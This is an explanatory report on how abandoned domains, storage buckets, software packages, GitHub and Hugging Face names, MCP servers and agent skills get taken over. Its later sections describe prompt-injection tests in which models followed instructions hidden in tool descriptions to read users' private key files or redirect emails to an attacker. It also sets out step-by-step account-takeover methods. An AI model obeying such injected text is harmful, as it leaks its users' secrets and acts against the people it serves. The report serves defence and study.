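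watchTowr claimed that an attacker with these buckets could have outdone the SolarWinds attack, in which spies hid malicious code in a software company's updates. The firm sells monitoring for exposed systems, and the experiment cannot support a comparison on that scale because the team never sent anyone a harmful file. Some callers would also have rejected one. Linux update tools check a cryptographic signature on what they download, and so does a common updater for Mac programs. But watchTowr also found installation scripts that made no such check, so the danger was real for at least some callers. Nobody knows what share of the 8 million requests could have led to an intrusion.

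Amazon took over almost all of the buckets and has blocked anyone from creating them again, while a few went back to their original owners. The two companies disagreed about who should fix the underlying problem. Amazon said in a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets Could Have Enabled Attacks Against Governments, Big Firms* that its service was working as expected and that customers had deleted buckets which other applications still used. It pointed to a feature from 2020 that lets a caller specify which account must own a bucket. The feature protects only callers whose owners set it up, so it doesn't help with an old script on a stranger's computer.

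Benjamin Harris, watchTowr's chief executive, argued in The Record's *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets* that Amazon should never give a used bucket name to anyone else. This would protect old scripts too, though Harris acknowledged it might make buckets harder to move between accounts. Amazon has since introduced a new way of naming buckets, which a later section examines.

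### Criminals as buyers and as former owners

In all of these experiments, researchers took over the abandoned names. Lever and colleagues tried to find out how often criminals take them over instead. They compared 179 million domains that expired between 2008 and 2015 with public blacklists and records of the domains that malware contacted. They found 27,758 that were blacklisted only after expiring and 238,279 that malware contacted only after they expired. The two groups overlap and together make up about 0.15% of the expired domains.

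Lever and colleagues describe all of these domains as maliciously re-registered, but their evidence does not fully support this. They say elsewhere that contact from malware suggests abuse but does not guarantee it. Even a criminal who bought an expired domain may have wanted any cheap name and gained nothing from its past. But blacklists also miss a lot of abuse, and a buyer who only reads incoming mail would not appear on them. The number of expired domains that later appeared on blacklists rose from 784 between 2009 and 2012 to more than 9,000 in 2014, so the practice was probably growing.

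Criminals and spies also let their domains expire. Lever and colleagues registered an expired domain that a Chinese military hacking unit had used. A government research laboratory in Taiwan was still trying to contact the domain every three seconds, which suggests that a computer there had been infected for years. Anyone who knew how to communicate with the malware could have bought the domain and used it to take control of the infection.

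watchTowr did something similar on a larger scale in *Backdooring Your Backdoors* (2025). Intruders often leave a web shell, a page that lets them control the server, on a site they have broken into. Some web shell developers secretly make their shells report each new installation to a domain the developer owns. Typically, the page includes a tiny or hidden image hosted on that domain. When the intruder opens the page, the browser requests the image and reveals which site the request came from. Some shells also sent the intruder's password.

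watchTowr collected old web shells, extracted the domains they contacted and bought more than 40 that had expired, for around $20 each. Over 4,000 compromised systems reported to them, including the website of Nigeria's Federal High Court. A single type of shell accounted for more than 3,900 of the sites. watchTowr only logged the requests, but a criminal could have used them to find and enter the same systems. The Shadowserver Foundation has since turned the domains into a sinkhole, a harmless destination for such traffic, as CyberScoop's *Malicious hackers have their own shadow IT problem* reports.

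### Images in AI training datasets

Developers of AI models have also relied on links to domains that later expired. Many large collections of training images are only lists of web addresses, with a description of the picture at each. Each user downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after the list was compiled. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that a stranger could buy expired domains from such a list and replace the pictures. The old descriptions would remain, so a model would learn from pictures that don't match their descriptions.

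Researchers found that an attacker could control a modest fraction of several popular image datasets by buying expired domains that the datasets still linked to. Those domains had been on sale for months, but the researchers saw no sign that anyone was already doing this. A dataset's list of links could include a digital fingerprint of each original image so that a download program could reject replacements, but the program would also reject harmless changes, such as a smaller copy. It is unclear how much the datasets' maintainers have changed their practices since.

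### How many abandoned names still have callers?

The experiments show that programs can keep contacting an abandoned domain or bucket for years, but not how common this is, because the researchers chose names that looked promising. The study by So and colleagues included only domains with at least a million past lookups. watchTowr searched organisations with many users, registered buckets whose names "looked interesting", and did not report how many others it had passed over. Dividing watchTowr's 8 million requests by its 150 buckets would therefore not give a useful average for deleted buckets in general.

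Before their main study, So and colleagues ran a small test that came closest to a fair comparison. For a week they ran ten expired domains that had once been busy, ten that had never had much traffic, and ten machines with no domain name. The quiet domains received about as many requests as the machines with no domain name, and only two of the once-busy domains clearly received more. Twenty domains are too few for a reliable percentage, but the result suggests that most abandoned domains attract little traffic except from scanners.

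A domain's former use may predict how much traffic it gets after expiring better than an average across all domains would. Of the 201 domains in the main study, three had been APIs, addresses through which programs exchange data, and five had been name servers. All eight were among the busiest tenth, compared with only one of the 42 former gambling sites. The groups are small, but the web address of an AI agent or its tools is much more like an API than a gambling site.

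## How are abandoned software packages and accounts taken over?

A stranger who holds an old bucket or API address can record what callers send, while one who holds an old software package supplies code that callers will run. Most programs depend on packages written by other people, which a tool called a package manager fetches from a registry such as npm or PyPI. Companies' build servers, which assemble new versions of a program, often fetch packages with nobody watching. Many accept any newer compatible version, so a stranger who can publish under an old package's name may get code onto these servers without contacting anybody.

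Strangers can take over a software package by buying the expired domain behind a maintainer's email address, registering a package name that its owner deleted, or registering the account name under which the code used to be stored. Sometimes a tired maintainer gives the project away even though nothing has lapsed.

### Buying the domain behind an email address

A maintainer is someone with the right to publish new versions of a package. If the maintainer used an email address at a private domain and let the domain expire, the takeover goes like this:

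1. The attacker collects maintainers' email addresses from the registry's public data and checks which of the domains are for sale.
2. The attacker buys one and points its MX record at their own mail server.
3. The attacker asks the registry to reset the maintainer's password, and the reset link arrives in the attacker's mailbox.
4. The attacker logs in and publishes a new version of the package.

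Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, can prevent the login, but not if the second proof is a code sent to the same mailbox. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (Schmidt, Gegenhuber and colleagues, 2026) reports that npm sends the code there by default.

*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) measured how many npm packages were exposed because a maintainer's email domain was for sale. The researchers examined public data on 1.63 million packages, whose maintainers used about 93,000 email domains. A bulk search at a domain seller listed 5,346 of the domains as available. But 33 of the 50 that the researchers checked individually were not for sale, so they checked the whole list by hand and found 2,818 that were. Maintainers with addresses at those domains owned 8,494 packages.

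Most of those packages were obscure, and on average 2.4 other packages depended directly on each. But 33 were among the 14,892 most popular on npm, and 12,637 other packages depended on those 33. An attacker who wanted only popular packages that nobody had updated for two years could have started with 15 domains.

Zahan and colleagues measured exposure but did not try to take over an account. Some maintainers may have used two-factor authentication or logged in with a different address from the one they published. In a later, much smaller check, Schmidt and colleagues found no expired email domains behind the npm packages they identified inside iPhone apps.

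The researchers found packages open to takeover at CocoaPods, a registry for iPhone and Mac software. CocoaPods logs owners in through an emailed link instead of a password, so whoever controls the mailbox controls the account. Of the 8,243 email domains that package owners used, 107 were for sale, which exposed 213 packages. Of the 9,212 apps the researchers examined, 97 contained at least one of these packages. CocoaPods emails owners when a new version is published, but not when an owner is added or removed. An attacker could therefore remove the other owners, publish a harmful version and add them back without any of them being notified.

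### The takeover of ctx

In 2022, someone used this method to take over ctx, a small Python package on PyPI. Its owner had last published a version in December 2014, and the owner's email domain expired in December 2016, according to CrowdStrike's *Detecting Poisoned Python Packages*. The domain then went unused for more than five years.

Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project* reconstructs the attack from PyPI's logs. On 14 May 2022 the attacker registered the domain at 18:40, reset the owner's password at 18:52 and uploaded a malicious version at 19:18. This version read the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and API keys, and sent them to the attacker's server. PyPI removed the package on 24 May, after several people reported it, and blocked the name.

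PyPI served about 27,000 malicious copies of ctx in those ten days, but the number of victims was probably much smaller. The package had about 1,600 downloads a day before the attack, and most of the increase came from mirrors, which are computers that copy everything new on PyPI. Only one other PyPI package listed ctx as a dependency.

According to Python Security, users could have protected themselves by requesting a specific version and checking the file's hash, a digital fingerprint. Requesting a specific version would not have been enough on its own, because on 21 May the attacker deleted the original files and, four minutes later, uploaded malicious ones under the same version number, 0.1.2.

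Download figures can be similarly misleading for PHPass, a PHP library that a stranger took over at about the same time. CNCF's *PyPI Library ctx and PHP's PHPass compromised due to account takeover* cites 2.5 million downloads, but the project had deleted its releases the previous September, as Risky Biz News reported, and most developers had already moved to other libraries.

PyPI has since begun checking for expired email domains. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, has a different weakness. Anyone who proves control of example.com can publish packages whose names start with com.example. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that the domain ownership behind 15% of these name groups had ended. In 214 of the groups, someone published after the domain got a new owner. This does not show abuse, because the publisher could have been the old owner, whose access Maven Central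 does not withdraw. Schmidt and colleagues add that Maven Central's staff handle some ownership checks themselves and might refuse a newcomer. Neither study tested whether they would.

### Registering a deleted package name

When an owner deletes a package from PyPI, its name immediately becomes available to other users. *Revival Hijack* describes a test by the security firm JFrog, which published version 1.0.0 of an empty package, deleted it, and then published version 4.0.0 under the same name from another account. PyPI's installer, pip, listed the second package as an update to the first and installed it without a warning.

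JFrog counted about 120,000 deleted names in 2024, and owners were deleting another 309 packages a month on average. Its headline figure of 22,000 excludes spam and malware, and includes only packages that had more than 100,000 downloads or had been active for over six months, so it could include packages that hardly anybody used.

To keep criminals out, JFrog registered more than 60 of the most downloaded names and put empty packages under them. It counted almost 200,000 downloads in three months. Nearly nine in ten were for jaydebeapi3. Its owner had deleted it in 2019, but IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used programming tool, was still recommending it.

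For the other names, past popularity did not reliably predict how often JFrog's replacement packages were downloaded. The package fluidasserts had more than 10 million downloads before its owner deleted it, but its replacement did not make JFrog's top ten, where the last entry had 395 downloads. Mirrors, which copy packages automatically, might account for much of a number that small. However, JFrog numbered its packages 0.0.0.1 so that computers with an older copy would not replace it. An attacker would choose a very high number and reach those computers too. JFrog, which sells tools for checking packages, also wrote that most of the downloads would have led to a computer running an attacker's code, but it could not test that with empty packages.

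Criminals had already used the method. The owner of pingdomv3, a tool for a website-monitoring service, released a final version on 27 March 2024 with a notice to stop using it, and deleted the package three days later. Almost immediately, a stranger registered the name and uploaded the same code as a "redeveloped" version. On 12 April the stranger added hidden code that, if it was running on a build server, fetched more code from the internet and ran it. JFrog's scanners detected the change that day, and PyPI blocked the name. The attacker's server returned nothing when JFrog contacted it, so the attack's purpose remains unknown.

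PyPI's security team told JFrog that its users had been discussing a change to the deletion policy since July 2022 without reaching a conclusion. It added that PyPI warns owners before they delete a package and does not let anyone replace an individual released file. Neither measure stops a stranger from publishing a new version under the old name. CERT.at (2026) reported in March that strangers could still reuse deleted names, and described an attempt to do so with a package called umap.

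### Registering an old GitHub account name

Some registries list packages but do not store them. CocoaPods, for instance, points the package manager to the code, which is usually on the code-hosting site GitHub. A project's GitHub address contains the owner's account name and the project name, so whoever controls the account name controls the address.

A GitHub account name can become available to others after its owner deletes or renames the account. Anyone can take a deleted account's name after 90 days, according to GitHub's *Personal account reference*. For renamed accounts, GitHub's *Username changes* mentions no waiting period. GitHub redirects requests for a renamed account's projects to their new addresses, but a project's redirect ends if the new holder of the old name creates a project with the same title.

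The redirect hides the risk that someone else will take the old name. Suppose a developer called anna renames her account to anna-dev. Programs that request anna/parser still get her code, so nobody corrects the address. If a stranger then registers anna and creates a project called parser, the same programs will get the stranger's code instead.

GitHub permanently retires some combinations of account and project name so that nobody can reuse them to take over a project. It does this if the project had more than 100 clones, or complete copies, in the week before the owner deleted or renamed the account, according to GitHub's *Username reference*. Heavy use in GitHub's automation service also qualifies a project. GitHub introduced the rule in 2018, two months after the owner of go-bindata, a popular programming tool, deleted his account. Donat Studios called it "a decent half step" and wanted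 GitHub to retire every name of a deleted account.

Schmidt and colleagues tested how well the rule protects CocoaPods packages. Of the 83,632 GitHub addresses in the registry, 5,056 had an abandoned account name. Of these, 236 redirected to a project with at least 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity. The researchers filled in GitHub's form for a new project at each of the 236 addresses but stopped before creating it, because that would have broken the redirect. GitHub would have let them take 186.

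The researchers were surprised that 42 of the exposed projects had more than 1,000 stars, because they expected GitHub to retire any name with over 5,000 downloads. But GitHub's documentation applies that threshold to container images, a different kind of package. For an ordinary project, GitHub counts how many copies people made in a single week, measured when the owner leaves. A project can have thousands of stars from its best years but few recent copies by then.

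The rule worked better for packages in the Go programming language. Schmidt and colleagues found 30 free account names behind the dependencies of popular Go projects, and GitHub's retirements protected all but seven. They suspect that the rule missed those seven because most downloads come from a central server that keeps copies of Go packages, and these downloads don't count towards GitHub's threshold.

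New references to old addresses may also keep appearing. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) warns that a language model may write a project's former address into the settings files it generates. Catalogues of tools for AI agents also often link to GitHub accounts, and the next section covers what happens when those accounts lapse.

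### Giving the project to a stranger

Registries can hold names and check domains, but neither measure helps if a package's owner chooses to give an attacker control. That happened to event-stream, an npm package with 1.9 million weekly downloads and 1,592 dependent packages, according to Haacked (2018).

Dominic Tarr, who created the npm package event-stream, had barely updated it for a couple of years when a stranger offered to help, according to Snyk. Tarr gave the stranger publishing rights after they made some real contributions. On 9 September 2018 the new maintainer released a version that depended on another package, flatmap-stream, which contained malicious code. Nobody alerted npm's security team until 26 November.

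npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* explains why the code was hard to find. It was encrypted, and the key was the public description of one particular program, the Bitcoin wallet Copay. On any other developer's computer the code did nothing. When Copay's developers built a new version of the wallet, it added itself to the app, where it looked for users with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and stole their keys. Copay first said that no infected version had reached the public, but later confirmed that several had.

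Many other packages have maintainers who might welcome such an offer. Zahan and colleagues found that 58.7% of npm packages had gone two years without a change. Among the popular ones, 645 had no maintainer active anywhere on npm. Tarr still owned many packages, and 62% of them were inactive. An inactive package may simply be finished, so these figures show how many packages might be handed over, not how many are in trouble.

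A takeover may even make a project look healthier, because the attacker is the one doing the maintenance work. Nesbitt makes this point in *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* about event-stream and about xz, a compression tool whose overworked maintainer accepted a helper after a two-year campaign of persuasion. Some npm maintainers surveyed by Zahan and colleagues wanted a warning whenever a package they use changes hands, which would at least tell them when to look more closely.

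### How dependent projects respond

All of these takeovers do less harm if callers stop using a package after its owner has left. *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, by Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, measures how often callers stop.

Of 28,100 widely used npm packages, 4,108 (15%) were abandoned between 2015 and 2020, even under a strict definition. A package counted as abandoned if its maintainers had said so, for example by archiving the project on GitHub, which makes it read-only and adds a banner. It also counted if at least two years of regular work were followed by two years of none.

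The researchers then took a sample of 2,288 projects on GitHub that depended directly on one of these packages and were still active themselves. By September 2023 only 18% had removed it, after an average of 13.5 months. They compared this with how projects respond to new versions of packages that are still maintained:

| Event | Projects that responded | Average time for those that did |
|---|---|---|
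| Package abandoned | 18% | 13.5 months |
| Ordinary update released | 17% | 10.5 months |
| Security fix released | 44% | 8.5 months |

The table leaves out projects that install new versions automatically. About a third of ordinary updates and 70% of security fixes reach projects that way. Automatic installation is good for security as long as the right person is publishing, but it delivers a hijacker's version just as quickly. There is no equivalent setting that automatically removes an abandoned package.

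Some projects may have had good reason to do nothing, since an abandoned package often keeps working. The 22 maintainers interviewed for *Designing Abandabot* said that whether they needed to respond depended on how deeply they had built the package into their own code, how important its function was, whether an alternative existed, and outside pressures. Miller and colleagues also stopped following projects that became inactive, so 18% is lower than the share that would eventually have removed the package if they had all stayed active.

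At any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove a package whose maintainers had announced its end as one whose maintainers had stopped work without notice (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). The researchers adjusted for differences in the dependent projects' age, size, activity and management practices.

The comparison was observational, and maintainers who post a notice may differ in other ways, such as recommending a replacement. The researchers also started counting at different points for the two groups. For a silent package, they counted from the last change to its code, when nobody could yet have known that it was the last. Part of the difference is therefore the time people needed to notice the silence, though a notice is also meant to spare them that wait. The effect seems real, and posting a notice takes a departing maintainer very little effort, but the overall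 removal rate was 18%, so most projects must have kept the package even after a notice.

Contacting dependent projects directly might do more. On average, only 19 active projects on GitHub depended directly on an abandoned package, few enough to write to. Miller and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. GitHub's own list of dependents mixes these projects with thousands of inactive or indirect ones and leaves out private projects.

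### Deleting, archiving or handing over

A departing maintainer's last step determines what callers receive and who can change it.

| Last step | What callers receive | Who can publish next |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the package from PyPI | An error, until somebody takes the name | Anyone who registers the name |
| Rename the GitHub account | The same code, through a redirect | The owner, or a stranger who takes the old account name if GitHub has not retired the address |
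| Archive the project and leave the package in place | The old code, without further fixes | The owner, or a stranger who takes over the owner's account |
| Hand the project over | Whatever the new maintainer publishes | The new maintainer |

Deletion has one advantage: something breaks, so callers find out. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that GitHub drop its redirects so that users would complain and owners would correct the address. But the break only protects callers until someone registers the name again, because a build server that retries every night will accept whatever appears there. The owner of pingdomv3 had already published a clear warning, and users would have been safer if the owner had then left the package up instead of deleting it.

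Archiving a package keeps anyone else from registering its name, and the notice gives at least some projects a reason to stop using it. The old code stays available, along with any security flaws that people discover later. Archiving a project on GitHub also does not close the owner's account at npm or PyPI. The attacker took over ctx through its owner's PyPI account, when the package had not been updated for more than seven years. A maintainer who archives a package therefore still has to protect the login, most simply by using an email address that will not expire and turning on two-factor authentication.

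A registry can remove that burden by refusing all new versions. CocoaPods planned to do so from December 2026, which would make a stolen account useless for publishing. The change would not protect packages whose code CocoaPods fetches from an abandoned GitHub address, because a stranger who takes over the address can change that code without changing anything in the registry.

Handing over an abandoned package is the only choice that can bring callers security fixes, but it is also the only one that leaves them trusting somebody new without being told. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) recommends giving abandoned packages to community organisations whose volunteers look after them. An established group is easier to vet than a stranger who emails an offer to help, but the recommendation comes with no measurement of whether such groups prevent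 takeovers.

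## Can the components of AI agents be taken over in the same way?

Many catalogues of tools and skills for AI agents store only links, mostly to GitHub. A stranger who registers an old GitHub account name may therefore be able to replace an agent's tool, just as they could a CocoaPods package. AI models can be taken over in a similar way on Hugging Face, where developers share them.

### Listings of MCP servers

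Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 MCP servers from six registries in June and July 2025. Two of the registries, npm and Smithery, store the servers' files. The other four (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) only link to them, and more than 99% of their 52,539 entries led to GitHub. Li and Gao tried every link in these four and checked whether the GitHub accounts named in them still existed.

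They found 1,379 dead links that the registries still listed. For 212 of them, the GitHub account was also gone, so a stranger could eventually register its name and control what people reached through the registry's link. Another 304 links still worked, but only because GitHub redirected them from renamed accounts whose old names were available to register.

About 6.75% of the links on the mcp.so registry were dead, compared with 0.14% on Pulse MCP. Almost all the deleted accounts were in listings on mcp.so and MCP Market, while about half of the renamed accounts were in listings on MCP Store. In 139 of the renamed cases, the registry also listed a server with the same title under the new account name. Users then saw two entries and could easily choose the one open to takeover.

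Li and Gao did not try to register any of these names, and GitHub might have refused some. An account deleted less than 90 days earlier would probably have looked free in their test, and GitHub permanently retires the addresses of heavily copied projects. Some servers also appear in several registries, so the 516 listings may represent fewer servers.

Li and Gao reported their findings to mcp.so and received no reply. They had also found nine GitHub access tokens there, which server owners had pasted into public setup examples by mistake. Five still worked, and a stranger could have used them to change the owners' code without waiting for a name to lapse. When Li and Gao collected the data again, they found only one token, which had expired. Evidently either mcp.so or the owners had removed or replaced the others, but it is unclear which. Li and Gao mention no reply from the other registries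 and no change in how any of them handle dead links.

Some MCP servers run at their own web address, which someone else can take over if the domain expires. OX Security, which sells software security tools, examined 15,465 listings from five registries, which used 5,095 different hostnames. Its research team lead reports in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) that 2.3% of the hostnames no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would receive requests from any agents still set up to use those servers, but the article does not estimate how many there were.

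Taking over a web address would affect those agents at their next request. Someone who has downloaded a server's code from GitHub keeps running the old copy, unless their settings fetch the newest version at every start. Li and Gao point out that a common way of starting servers from npm fetches the newest version if the settings specify "latest".

### Tools that remain in the conversation history

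A dangling reference can also form inside a single agent. Li and Gao tested four *host applications*, the programs in which people work with a language model and which connect it to MCP servers. With each request, the host sends the model a list of available tools along with the earlier conversation. If the user removes an MCP server, its tools disappear from the list, but the conversation may still mention them. The following can then happen:

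1. The user reopens an old conversation and asks for something that a removed tool used to do.
2. The model finds no suitable tool in the current list, but finds the old one in the conversation and asks the host to run it.
3. The host tries to run the tool without checking that it still exists, and the call fails.
4. The host sends the error message to the model, which may then choose an unsuitable tool instead.

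Li and Gao call this a *context-dangling tool*. They tested Cursor, Windsurf and Cline with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4 only, running each combination five times. None of the hosts checked whether the requested tool still existed. Windsurf handled the situation best and Cline worst. The test was too small to show how often this happens in ordinary use, and developers have since released newer models.

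A stranger gains nothing when a call to a missing tool fails, but the danger would be greater if another server offered a tool with the same name. A separate fault in Cursor makes that easier to imagine. When two servers each offered a tool called send_email, Cursor always ran the one listed first, even if the model had chosen the other. Cursor's developers acknowledged the behaviour and classed it as a functional issue. Li and Gao did not test the two faults together, so this kind of takeover remains hypothetical. Anyone retiring a tool should also close the saved conversations that mention it, because removing the server from the settings leaves those mentions in place.

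### Agent skills

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) covers 238,180 different agent skills collected from GitHub and three registries. One registry, ClawHub, stores the skills itself, so losing a GitHub account name does not change what its users download. The other two, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, have installation tools that fetch skills from GitHub.

The Skills.sh registry adds a skill when somebody installs it with the Skills.sh command-line tool, provided the tool's usage reporting is on. Authors do not have to submit their skills, so an author who renames a GitHub account may not know that the registry still points to the old name.

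The researchers registered the abandoned account names and then checked whether they could reuse the old project names, as Schmidt had done for CocoaPods packages in an earlier study. GitHub would have let them recreate seven projects, which 121 skills pointed to. Skills.sh listed 77 of these skills, and SkillsDirectory listed the other 44.

Holzbauer and colleagues then kept the account names so that nobody else could register them. This protects the skills' users for as long as the researchers hold the accounts. They also told the registries about the problem and recommended distributing skills directly, as ClawHub does. The paper doesn't report a response.

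Most of the exposed skills on Skills.sh had few users, with a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032. The researchers had to register each GitHub account by hand, so they tested only projects with at least five stars. In another part of the study, they sampled projects that each contained a skill flagged by scanners, and 43% of those had no stars. There are therefore probably more hijackable skills than they found, though most of the others would be obscure.

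### Models on Hugging Face

An agent's language model can also come from an address that now belongs to someone else. A model on Hugging Face is identified by its author's account name and its title, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1. Programs usually request a model by this name and receive whatever is there at the time. If the author deletes the account, anyone can register its name. If the author moved the model to another account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests for the model's old name until somebody registers the deleted account's name, as GitHub does.

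In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, showed that such a takeover could reach customers of two large cloud companies. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry each have a catalogue from which customers can start a Hugging Face model in a few steps. In both catalogues, the researchers found several models whose authors had deleted their accounts. Google had marked such models with a green tick to show it had verified that they would run on Vertex AI.

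For each catalogue, Saraf and Balassiano registered one of the missing authors' names and uploaded a model under the old title. They hid a program in the model that ran when the cloud platform started it, connected to their server and accepted commands. On Google's platform, the program gave them access to an isolated environment with limited reach. On Microsoft's, they obtained the permissions of the endpoint that ran the model, which could have given an attacker a foothold in a customer's cloud account. They removed the hidden program after each demonstration.

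The researchers also searched GitHub and found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that requested models under names a stranger could register. The model catalogue of Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, had the same problem.

Google now checks every day for models whose authors have disappeared and prevents customers from deploying them on Vertex AI, a change it made after Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions no other platform change. A daily check should catch most abandoned models, though it might miss a name that somebody registers between two checks. It doesn't protect people who fetch models directly from Hugging Face, and Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

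Hugging Face had known about the problem since at least 2023, when the security firm Legit Security reported that strangers could register the old names of renamed accounts. According to Legit Security's *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted*, Hugging Face replied that it already had a mechanism for popular names. The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* describes this mechanism as automatically retiring the most popular models' old names. But Legit Security had taken over sberbank-ai, the former name of an account whose models had more than 250,000 downloads. Hugging Face blocked that name by hand after the report. Two years later, Unit 42 demonstrated that strangers could still register at least some names that large cloud companies relied on.

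Users can protect themselves by requesting a specific revision of a model. Hugging Face identifies each revision by a string calculated from its contents, so a stranger who takes over the model's name cannot upload a different model under the same identifier, and a request for the original revision fails. This is safer than requesting a version number, which the attacker who took over ctx reused. But it only helps people who chose the revision before the takeover.

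### When the caller is an agent

An ordinary program that contacts a taken-over address is built to receive something specific, such as an update file or a list of prices. To control the program, the stranger usually has to supply code that it will run. An agent also reads ordinary text, and its language model may treat that text as an instruction. Writing text to exploit this is called *prompt injection*. A stranger who controls the address can write what the agent should do next, and the agent may do it with its own credentials, as with the returns policy in the shop example.

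Li and Gao tested whether agents would follow such instructions, using MCP servers they had built themselves. One server offered a tool for adding two numbers, with a description instructing the model to first read the user's private key file and include its contents in the request. In 35 runs across the four hosts, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always followed instructions in a tool's description to misuse the host's own tools in this way, although Gemini sometimes noted that an instruction looked abnormal. GPT-4o followed such instructions in 7 of 15 runs when they were in the tool's description, and in 14 of 15 when they were in an error message from the tool.

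A harmful tool description can also affect a tool on another server. In another test, one tool's description contained an instruction to send all emails to the attacker. The model then changed the recipient when it used a legitimate email tool, without running the harmful one. This worked in most combinations of model and host, although Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call. A company with a well-maintained email server could therefore still have its emails sent to an attacker if its agent also uses an abandoned server that a stranger has taken over.

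These tests show what a stranger could do after a takeover, although they did not involve abandoned names. The hosts fetch new tool descriptions when they restart and don't check them for harmful instructions, so a stranger's description could reach people who installed the server long ago. By default, the hosts ask the user to approve each tool call, but users can turn this off, and usually nobody is available to approve calls when an agent runs overnight. Newer models may follow harmful text less often than the ones Li and Gao tested, which would lower the success rates, but the hosts would still not check the descriptions for harmful instructions.

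A takeover can be dangerous even if the agent itself holds no powerful credential. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes MCP servers that log in once with extensive permissions to a service such as Slack, then carry out every request without checking who sent it. A stranger who can influence what the agent requests can use those permissions indirectly. The study examined how the servers handle permission, not what happens after a takeover.

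A test by the security firm AIR in June 2026 came closer to a takeover. The firm published a harmless skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how AIR replaced the text at that address after the skill had passed the registries' checks. AIR controlled the address throughout, so this was not a takeover, but a stranger who bought an expired domain that a skill links to could make the same change. A scanner that only examines the skill's own files would miss this change because those files stay the same. AIR, which sells protection against such attacks, says the skill reached 26,000 agents, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026).

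Agents with web search also contact addresses that nobody put in their settings, because they choose addresses while they work. The owner of an older program can find the addresses it calls by searching the code, since its developers put them there. Antipov (2026), in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* ("The domain died, but the search engine remembers it"), reports that AIR ran about 2,000 searches typical of AI assistants, examined around 6,500 sites, and found 36 domains that still appeared in the results although nobody owned them. One of them, pyquestions.com, appeared in answer to a question about a Python error. AIR described how a buyer could put instructions for agents there, but gave no evidence that anyone had used such domains for mass attacks.

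Websites use llms.txt files to describe their contents to language models. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found references to unclaimed names in these files on 120 domains, and that agents installed suspicious code inside corporate networks. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test would provide that agents in real companies act on names a stranger could claim. However, some of the names may never have had an owner, since TechRadar attributes the risk to invented as well as outdated documentation.

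Other sources argue that a takeover could give an attacker control of an agent, but they don't test this. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists the takeover of an abandoned server's name as a threat. Bachu (2026), in *Dangling DNS*, describes an AI assistant that opens a page on a company's hijacked subdomain. Hidden text on the page tells it to summarise internal documents, and the summary ends up back on the page, where the attacker collects it. Li and Gao's results make the first steps plausible. The last step is less certain, because many assistants show their answer only to the user, so the attacker would need another way to get the summary. Akamai, which published the article, sells a service that finds dangling DNS records.

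### The scale of the problem

Only small shares of the components and sites that researchers examined were open to takeover:

| Component | Exposed | Share | How researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP servers in four link-only registries (Li and Gao) | 516 of 52,539 listings | 1.0% | Asked GitHub whether the account existed |
| MCP servers' web addresses (The Hacker News) | 6 of 5,095 hostnames | 0.1% | Looked for expired domains |
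| Agent skills (Holzbauer and colleagues) | 121 of 238,180 skills | 0.05% | Registered the account names and tested the project titles |
| Sites in search results for AI assistants (Antipov) | 36 of about 6,500 sites | 0.6% | Looked for unregistered domains |

The figures do not show which kind of component is safest, because the checks and units differ. The total for skills also includes skills on ClawHub, which strangers could not take over in this way. On SkillsDirectory alone, about 0.25% of skills could be taken over. Unit 42 did not report what share of Hugging Face models was exposed.

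A small share can still matter if it includes names that many agents use. Hijacked names were also a small share of the cloud names that Frieß and colleagues monitored, yet they affected almost a third of the Fortune 500. For agent components, the important unknown is how many agents still call the abandoned names. watchTowr measured the use of abandoned storage buckets by registering them and recording the requests they received. Li and Gao did not do this for MCP servers, and the download counts for skills only show how many people once installed them.

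### Confirmed attacks

There appears to be no confirmed case yet of a criminal taking over an abandoned agent component and using it to control the agents that still called it. The closest cases involve names that belonged to an agent project or appeared in agent skills.

In January 2026 Peter Steinberger renamed Clawdbot, a popular open-source AI assistant, to Moltbot after Anthropic objected to the name. Strangers took the old GitHub and X account names within seconds of their release, according to Malwarebytes' *Clawdbot’s rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* (2026). Malwarebytes writes that these included the project's GitHub organisation, but Steinberger said in posts quoted in IBTimes UK's *Moltbot Is Here* that only his personal GitHub account was affected and that GitHub had resolved the problem. The strangers used his identity to promote fraudulent cryptocurrencies. They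 did take over released names, but to deceive people rather than to send instructions to agents. The case also shows that releasing a name even briefly is risky when somebody is already watching it.

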